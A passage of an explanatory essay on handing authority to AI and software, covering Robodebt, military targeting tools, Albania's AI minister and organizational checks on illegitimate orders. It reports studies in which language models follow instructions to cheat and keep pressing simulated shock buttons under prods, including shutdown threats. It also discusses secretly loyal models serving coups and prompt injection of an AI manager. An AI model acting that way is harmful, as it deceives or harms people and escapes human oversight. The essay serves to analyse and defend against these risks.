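| Automated official decisions | Robodebt in Australia | Parliament and the head of a department | Ministers and courts | Often not at first |
| Recommendations passed down a chain of command | Military targeting software | The commanders who adopt it | The same commanders, and perhaps the supplier | The analyst does, but whoever fires the weapon may not |
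| A public title | Diella, Albania's AI minister | The prime minister | The prime minister | Yes |
| Drafts that officials sign | A city ordinance in Brazil | Whoever signs or votes | The same people, or a court | Usually not |

### A post in a firm

A company can give an AI system a manager's work, but the company remains the employer. An employee who refuses a lawful instruction from the system therefore risks the same discipline as one who refuses a human manager.

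Company law is stricter about the top posts. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named a program called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Courts could not hold the program responsible despite its title, so the people who appointed it remained answerable to them.

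### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used a computer program to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The program compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the program spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the whole year would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. She was entitled to every payment, but she would have to find old payslips to prove it.

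Australian law allowed the agency to automate such decisions. The Social Security (Administration) Act lets the department head use a computer program to make decisions, which then count as the department head's own. But the law did not allow the agency to raise a debt based on an average alone. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began.

The letters came in the department's name and did not explain the averaging. Australia's Ombudsman found in 2017 that early letters also omitted the phone number of the team handling the cases. Many recipients must have assumed that an official had looked at their file. Some paid because they trusted the government's calculations, and others because debt collectors were calling or the agency had taken their tax refund. Only the first group was deferring to authority, and nobody knows how large it was.

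The staff are a clearer case, because no debt collector was pursuing them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 about what was wrong with the scheme. In March of that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it continued to rely on averaging alone until November 2019, just before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

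When the court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and people designed and defended it. A department determined to save money might have done something similar with clerks, but they would have had to work through the files, and more of them might have objected as Taylor did. Staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year before the change, and afterwards the system could send that many letters in a week.

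### Targeting software

Military targeting software usually recommends targets, and an officer decides whether to attack them. The laws of war make the people who plan and approve an attack responsible for checking the target. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive covers weapon systems, and an officer who approves a recommendation has exercised some judgment, however brief.

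The most detailed account of how briefly people may review an AI system's decisions comes from Israel's war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a program of that name, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army checked a sample, found the program right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the reasons for each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval".

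The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the program was only a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily test their account. If it is accurate, the program had become an authority in practice, because officers acted on its output without judging its merits themselves. They could do so because their commanders had told them the program was good enough.

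The evidence from the 2026 war on Iran is more disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

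A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That rate is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. An outdated database could also have misled an officer working entirely by hand. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

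The supplier's power to withdraw its software is also in dispute. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, partly because it accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. By that reasoning, a military should prefer software that nobody outside the chain of command can switch off.

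### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that a program called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for artificial intelligence and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people find services on a government website.

The law gave Diella much less authority than the announcement did. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. In a video shown to parliament three days later, the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members, who also disputed the result of the last election, walked out.

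Rama's office has since said, in a statement quoted in Transitions' *Albania’s AI Turn* (2026), that Diella makes no administrative or legal decisions on its own and that responsibility stays with the person or institution using it. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) found that Diella was still a chatbot in February. The actor whose face and voice it uses was suing for €1 million because she had agreed to represent a website assistant, not a minister.

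By August the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organization. Neither had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Rama kept promoting the project and presented it to the UN General Assembly on 25 September, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

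Diella therefore has the highest title of any system in this comparison and apparently the least power. Nobody has shown that an Albanian official ever followed an instruction from it. But Diella could gain power without a new decree. If it began to score bids, a procurement officer who overruled it might have to explain why he preferred his own judgement to that of a system the prime minister had called incorruptible, while an officer who accepted its scores would have nothing to explain. Rama would still be formally responsible, but he could hardly check each tender himself.

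### Drafts that officials sign

Software can also write an instruction that a human then issues. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, later revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a short prompt. He told the Associated Press that his colleagues would not even have voted on it if they had known.

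The ordinance was valid because the council had passed it, regardless of who had drafted it. The councillors could read the text before voting, and it seems to have been a reasonable measure. Officials have long signed what their staff wrote, so a machine's draft is dangerous mainly when nobody reads it properly.

In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal court in Mississippi, issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers noticed that the order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Wingate withdrew it and later told a senator that a law clerk had used the AI system Perplexity to help draft it, and that the draft had skipped the usual reviews.

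Mississippi's officials had to obey the order until Wingate replaced it, and they would have been right to. Checking who gave the order would not have helped them, just as it would not have helped the finance director at Fideuram. The state's lawyers caught the mistake because they knew the case well enough to judge the contents, and because an order full of wrong names is easy to doubt. A well-written draft that subtly favoured one side would have been much harder to spot.

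### Whether delegation adds up to a loss of control

In each of these cases a human could have withdrawn the software's authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this will become harder even if no AI system tries to seize power. A firm or ministry hands over a task because the software is cheaper or better, and its rivals then have to do the same. Each decision is sensible for whoever makes it, but institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI systems take over those roles, people lose bargaining power, and governments and companies have less reason to listen to them.

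On this view, the legal right to switch a system off becomes harder to use each year. For example, a welfare agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't easily return to checking files by hand, even if a court orders it to.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to keep control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. They think organizations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that those that deploy badly controlled systems lose money, customers or their licence to operate. They expect many jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI, through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs as well as a person approving each decision. They also doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at persuading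 others to act against their own interests.

They may well be right about persuasion, but none of the five routes depends on it. The welfare agency's program sent letters that gave no real argument, and hundreds of thousands of people paid.

Robodebt offers evidence for both sides. The courts stopped it and the government repaid the money, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But it ran for about two years and eight months after Carney's ruling, and because the program could not resist, argue or hide anything, the delay came entirely from people who had reasons to keep it going. Kulveit and colleagues could add that the agency did not yet depend heavily on the program. How long institutions take to suspend an automated system after someone shows that it is wrong, and whether that time is growing, would be better evidence of who is right than the number of tasks they have handed over.

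Madison Mills's report for Axios, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), prompted leaders of AI companies to argue publicly about the same question in November 2026. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Axios had reported that some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned against a loss of "agency and control".

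Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) writes that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. According to The Straits Times, Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

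None of them defended handing government over to AI, though they all sell systems that make decisions for people. Amodei's reply distinguishes between AI that governs a society and AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car. That distinction is clear for a car but harder to apply to a government office, where calculating a welfare debt is a task that also decides what a citizen owes the state. A country could reject rule by AI and still delegate most of its administration to AI one task at a time.

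### Machines in place of subordinates who might refuse

Software can also replace the person who receives the order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this removes an old limit on anyone who wants to seize power. A would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, for example, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. A leader with enough capable AI systems might not need such people to cooperate.

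Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state or company could openly deploy systems loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone could secretly build such a loyalty into systems that a government later buys. A few people could also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) describes a related worry that a handful of companies working closely with governments will control the most powerful systems, and that safety will depend on the rivalries of the people who run them.

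Replacing human subordinates with copies of one AI model can make an illegal plan much more likely to be carried out. Suppose the plan needs 100 people, any of whom could stop it by refusing, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. If the work is done by 100 copies of a model that has the same 10% chance of refusing, and all the copies respond alike, the chance is 90%.

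Human subordinates are less of a safeguard than this suggests. As Battalion 101 shows, they don't decide independently, and a commander can usually replace one who refuses. Identical copies could also be a safeguard, because a model trained to refuse such orders would refuse in every post at once. Plotters would then have to alter the model, which might leave evidence, or use a different one.

Researchers have some evidence on how readily current methods produce machines that refuse instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarizes 13 studies that Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) ran with more than 8,000 participants. In two of the studies, people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls or declare income for tax on their behalf. The researchers gave the same instructions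 to GPT-4 and to human agents, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time.

| Task | People who followed instructions to cheat fully | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 showed the same pattern. These models are now old, and neither task hurt anyone, so the figures can't show what a current model would do if told to falsify an election. The researchers found that the best safeguard was a sentence in the user's instructions forbidding cheating in that particular task. This would help an honest user whose software might otherwise cheat, but a user who wants to cheat will leave the sentence out.

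Köbis and colleagues also found that people asked for more dishonesty when they didn't have to spell it out. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, but only 12% to 16% were when they could set a dial between accuracy and profit. A superior who uses such a dial never gives an order that anyone could refuse, and may not fully admit to himself that he has asked for dishonesty.

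In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 openly available language models in the position of Milgram's participants. A simple script played the experimenter and the learner. The model had to answer each instruction with a word indicating that it had pressed the next of 12 shock buttons or that it refused, and could then add comments. After a refusal, the experimenter used up to five prods. Each model went through 30 trials in each of eight conditions, for a total of 2,640 trials across all models. Most models reached the last button or came close to it.

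Many of the models wrote that they were distressed and pressed the button anyway, much like Milgram's participants. The resemblance may be shallow, because language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of Milgram's experiment, in which the participant usually protests and continues. A model may be completing a familiar story, or it may be treating the experiment as fiction. In half of the conditions, the last prod was a threat to shut the model down, which is closer to coercion than to authority. The models ranged from small ones that can run on a laptop to one with a trillion parameters, but did not include the strongest commercial systems.

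Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that part of the cause is a language model's tendency to continue whatever pattern is already in front of it, so after several presses it keeps pressing. Deleting a model's comments from the record, as companies do to save money on long tasks, made it more likely to continue. The record then contained the buttons it had pressed but not its earlier objections.

Some refusals also failed because of their format. A model sometimes objected in ordinary sentences but left out the required word. The program running the experiment treated this as a formatting error, discarded the answer and asked again, and the model sometimes pressed the button on the second attempt. Milgram's experimenter had to hear a participant refuse before urging him to go on, but in an automated office, software could discard a refusal before any person saw it.

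## How organizations stop illegitimate instructions

A company can try to protect its clerks from impostors by training them to be suspicious, or by setting up payments so that no employee can send money alone. The evidence for training is weak. Payment controls look more promising, though most do little when a harmful order comes from the real head of finance.

### One payment from request to release

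Suppose a clerk gets an email at 2 p.m., in the head of finance's name, telling her to pay a new supplier $240,000 by 4 p.m.

An employee who receives a request by email can confirm it with the supposed sender through a second channel, such as visiting his office or calling a number from the company's own directory. A number in a fraudulent email would reach the impostor. Replying to the email doesn't help if a criminal has broken into the supposed sender's mailbox, and a video call that the sender sets up proves little because it can be faked, as happened at Arup.

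If she skips the call, other checks may still stop the payment. In many companies, whoever makes payments can't add suppliers to the accounting system, so a colleague must enter the new bank details and should ask for a contract or purchase order first. Banks in Britain and the euro area also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. That catches an account in a stranger's name, but not one that criminals opened for a company with a suitable name.

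Under dual approval, a clerk can enter a payment, but the bank won't send it until a second employee logs in separately and approves it. The company may also hold a first payment to a new account until the next day, which removes the urgency that criminals rely on. The operations department that stopped the $2.85 million transfer in New York stepped in at about this stage.

After a fraudulent transfer, the company can ask its bank and the police to freeze the money. The FBI calls its process for this the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. According to the news site Security Point Break (2026), the bureau handled 3,900 such cases in 2025, covering several kinds of fraud, and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. These figures include only cases reported in time for the FBI to act, so the share of all stolen money that victims could recover is probably much lower.

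| Control | If an impostor sent the email | If the real head of finance wants a harmful payment |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back | He says he sent nothing | He confirms the order |
| Separate supplier set-up | The colleague finds no contract | He may supply one, or tell the colleague to hurry |
| Dual approval | The approver may ask what the payment is for | It helps if the approver does not report to him |
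| Overnight hold | He may see the payment and object | Others have time to object |
| Freezing the money | The bank may still recover it | Nobody may report it |

The effect of the earlier controls is harder to judge because companies seldom report the frauds they stopped. Dual approval depends on the approver checking requests himself. Suppose a clerk and an approver would each spot 60% of false requests. If they check independently, 16% get past both, compared with 40% if the approver accepts whatever the clerk has entered. An approver who refuses may also make it easier for the clerk to refuse, as the rebelling teachers did for Milgram's participants.

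### Training employees to recognize fraud

The best test of anti-phishing training comes from UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees, who failed if they clicked the link. The hospital system had randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page, either interactive or plain text, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

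Trained employees were 9.5% less likely to fail, a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about vacation policy. Training barely helped with the vacation email, which fooled between 30% and 32% of each trained group. On a message about a login account, which fooled few people even without training, it cut failures from 3.4% to about 1.1%.

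The two most effective emails were about vacation policy and the dress code, which an employer is entitled to set. Employees may have clicked because they are used to following such notices, or because they care about their vacations.

A criminal usually needs only one person to click. If he writes to 20 untrained employees and each has a 10% chance of clicking, there is an 88% chance that at least one will click. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82%.

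Employees who had recently completed an annual security course clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had completed it long before. The results were poor partly because few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions after a failed phishing test ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of these sessions. Those who had finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test, but they may already have been more careful.

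The trial measured clicks rather than payments, and an accounts clerk who clicks on a link might still question a $240,000 transfer. But a few seconds of reading is unlikely to prepare her for a phone call in the head of finance's voice.

Other studies disagree about the size and even the direction of training's effect. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Daniele Lain and colleagues, followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Half were shown a training page if they fell for a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months at an organization with more than 1,300 staff, but the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. One phishing email can fool twenty times as many people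 as another, so a falling failure rate may only mean that the later emails were less convincing.

Some of the benefit of phishing training may come from the reminder that phishing exists. Ho and colleagues report that in Lain's later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), employees who received training did no better than those who only got an email warning of consequences for failing again. Teaching people to pause may also help. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a 2017 field experiment with 355 people at a university, in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility to phishing more than additional training in rules did. The test came only ten days later, so the effect may not have lasted.

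Ho and colleagues think organizations with limited money should probably spend it on technical measures. A hardware security key won't complete a login on a fake website, and a password manager fills in a password only on the correct one. Both work even if the employee notices nothing wrong. But they protect passwords, so they don't stop a clerk from paying an impostor when she uses her own password on the bank's real website. The equivalent protection is a bank system that doesn't release the money on her approval alone.

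### The duty to refuse unlawful orders

Armies have long had to deal with criminal orders from genuine superiors. Under Article 8 of the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, a defendant who had followed a superior's orders was still responsible for his actions, but the tribunal could reduce his punishment.

Later law made some allowance for subordinates who followed unlawful orders. The statute of the International Criminal Court, adopted in 1998, allows the defence of superior orders if the accused had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. It treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as always manifestly unlawful.

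The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, but its military law has a similar test. Obedience is a defence unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The court-martial of Lieutenant Calley applied that test to his claim that he had been ordered to kill villagers at My Lai. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as orders to fire on shipwrecked people.

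A soldier who is unsure whether an order is lawful takes the least legal risk by obeying it. Military courts presume that an order is lawful, and they can punish a soldier who refuses it because he wrongly believes it isn't. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order that looked lawful usually has a defence.

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops. About four in five recognized a duty to disobey illegal orders, and 9% said they would obey any order. People are poor at predicting their own disobedience, so the survey is better evidence that troops know the rule than that they would follow it. Being allowed to refuse is not enough either, since hardly anyone in Battalion 101 accepted Trapp's offer.

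In November 2025, Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and retired Navy captain, and five other members of Congress released a video reminding service members that they must refuse unlawful orders. This led to a political dispute over whether soldiers may be reminded of the rule, and by whom. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes the letter of censure that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then issued. Hegseth called for the Pentagon to consider reducing Kelly's rank and pay, and threatened him with possible prosecution if he continued. He also objected to Kelly's criticism of strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs, including a second strike on two survivors of an earlier one. The administration has defended the second strike as lawful.

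Senator Mark Kelly sued Hegseth in January 2026. In February, prosecutors tried and failed to indict lawmakers over the video, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026). Two days after that failure was reported, Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026) reports that Hegseth vowed to appeal and called Kelly's conduct sedition.

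The government argued that the First Amendment did not protect the video because it encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that two of the three appeal judges doubted this argument in May, while the third seemed more sympathetic to the government. Murray (2026) reports in *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on* that in November the House of Representatives shelved a Republican-led attempt to impeach Hegseth over allegations including retaliation against Kelly.

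Kelly's supporters say the video only repeated established law. Protect Democracy's *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers* (2026) cites the Nuremberg charter and the Pentagon's manual. Because the video named no particular order, it is hard to read as a call to disobey a lawful one, but it also gave soldiers little help in deciding which orders to refuse.

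The lawsuit is only about whether the Pentagon can discipline a retired officer for what he says. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*, Leon wrote that no court had ever extended the limits on serving soldiers' speech to retired ones. Serving officers can't speak contemptuously of the president, so retired officers are among the few people with military experience who can publicly question an order. If the Pentagon could punish them too, serving soldiers would probably hear less about when they have a duty to refuse an order.

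### Training people to speak up

Subordinates often notice a mistake and say too little about it. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel but never insisted that he land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. American investigators recommended training captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be assertive.

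Airlines train crews to share information and question one another, a practice called crew resource management. First officers learn to raise a concern by getting the captain's attention, saying what is wrong, proposing an action and then asking for a decision. Captains learn to invite objections, which matters as much because junior officers have less to fear when a superior has asked for them.

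In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training. Crews liked it, and they generally learned from it and changed their behavior, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had made flying safer. Accidents became rarer over the same decades, but aircraft and warning systems also improved.

Hospitals have borrowed some of these methods. In read-back, a nurse writes down a doctor's telephone order and reads it aloud for the doctor to confirm or correct. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues studied 822 telephoned laboratory results in 2004 and found that read-back exposed an error in 3.5% of the calls. It catches speaking and hearing mistakes without requiring anyone to be suspicious or brave. It wouldn't have helped Hofling's nurses, because Dr Smith meant to order 20 mg and would have confirmed the dose.

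Under the two-challenge rule, someone who sees a danger must raise it again if the first warning gets no answer, and then go to a more senior person or stop the procedure. The rule makes objecting a duty, so a nurse who repeats a warning is doing her job and not just defying a doctor.

It is unclear how far training in such rules changes behaviour under pressure. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who attended beforehand did not speak up more than the others. Not all of Violato's students challenged the doctor, even after recent practice. Most of Rank and Jacobson's nurses, who could consult colleagues, tried to check the order, so hospitals may gain more from making it easy to get a second opinion.

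### How rank and time pressure weaken controls

Senior people can often waive the rules that protect them from impersonation. A finance director who calls customers back to verify their requests may not do the same with his own chairman. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that overriding controls was the main weakness in about a fifth of the employee frauds its members had described. A bank can make overrides harder by enforcing dual approval in software that the chairman can't change. Someone who asks for an exception then has to persuade a person outside his own chain of command.

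Controls also take time. If a company makes 200 payments a day and each callback takes five minutes, the calls use almost 17 hours of staff time. Most companies therefore check only large payments or new accounts, and a criminal who learns the threshold can stay below it. Hurried staff may also treat a check as a formality, because nearly every payment they check is genuine.

Checking who gave an order does not stop a harmful order from a real superior. From late 2000, Betty Vinson, an accountant at the American telecoms company WorldCom, entered false figures on her superiors' instructions. She objected and considered resigning, but kept making the entries, and later went to prison for five months. Calling the chief financial officer to confirm the instructions would not have helped, because he wanted the entries made.

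WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the company's accounting fraud in 2002. When the chief financial officer asked their head, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone the audit, she went to the board's audit committee. She could do this because the committee had authority over him. A clerk whose head of finance tells her to put last year's date on an invoice needs a similar route to someone who doesn't report to him.

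### When the instruction comes from an AI system

Calling back helps against someone who imitates an AI manager's messages, but not against a bad instruction from the AI manager itself. If Luna tells a shop assistant to buy something foolish, Luna will confirm the instruction. An outsider may also manipulate the real system, for example by hiding instructions in an email it reads (prompt injection). The resulting order would be genuine, as the Fideuram chairman's was. Asking for independent evidence of the reason for the order might expose the manipulation, but checking the sender would not.

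Dual approval and spending limits carry over better to AI systems, because they restrict the action no matter who asks for it. But the approver shouldn't be another AI system given the same information. In Andon Labs' replays, every model favored hiring the same doubtful applicant, so a second model's approval would have added little protection.

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, the act lets them drop it for police and border authorities, whose mistakes could lead to someone being detained.

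Having a person review software's decisions doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such review and argued that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also warned that a nominal human check can make faulty software seem acceptable. Green wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. A welfare agency could test this by adding known errors to a sample of cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

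A computer's recommendation does not make a war crime lawful, so soldiers still have a duty to refuse unlawful orders based on one. But the test of manifest illegality works only if the soldier can see what is wrong. An order to shoot prisoners is obviously criminal, but a name on a list or a set of coordinates doesn't show whether an attack would be lawful. An officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a target has little chance of recognizing an unlawful attack. He would need to see the evidence behind each recommendation and have time to question it.

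Rules that let staff challenge instructions work only if someone can act on the challenge. The Stockholm baristas could correct Mona, their AI boss, about the eggs, perhaps more comfortably than they would a human boss, since people seem to worry less about an AI's disapproval. Colleen Taylor took her warnings about Robodebt to the head of the department, but the scheme continued. A similar rule for automated decisions would need to give someone outside the department the power to suspend the system while they investigate.
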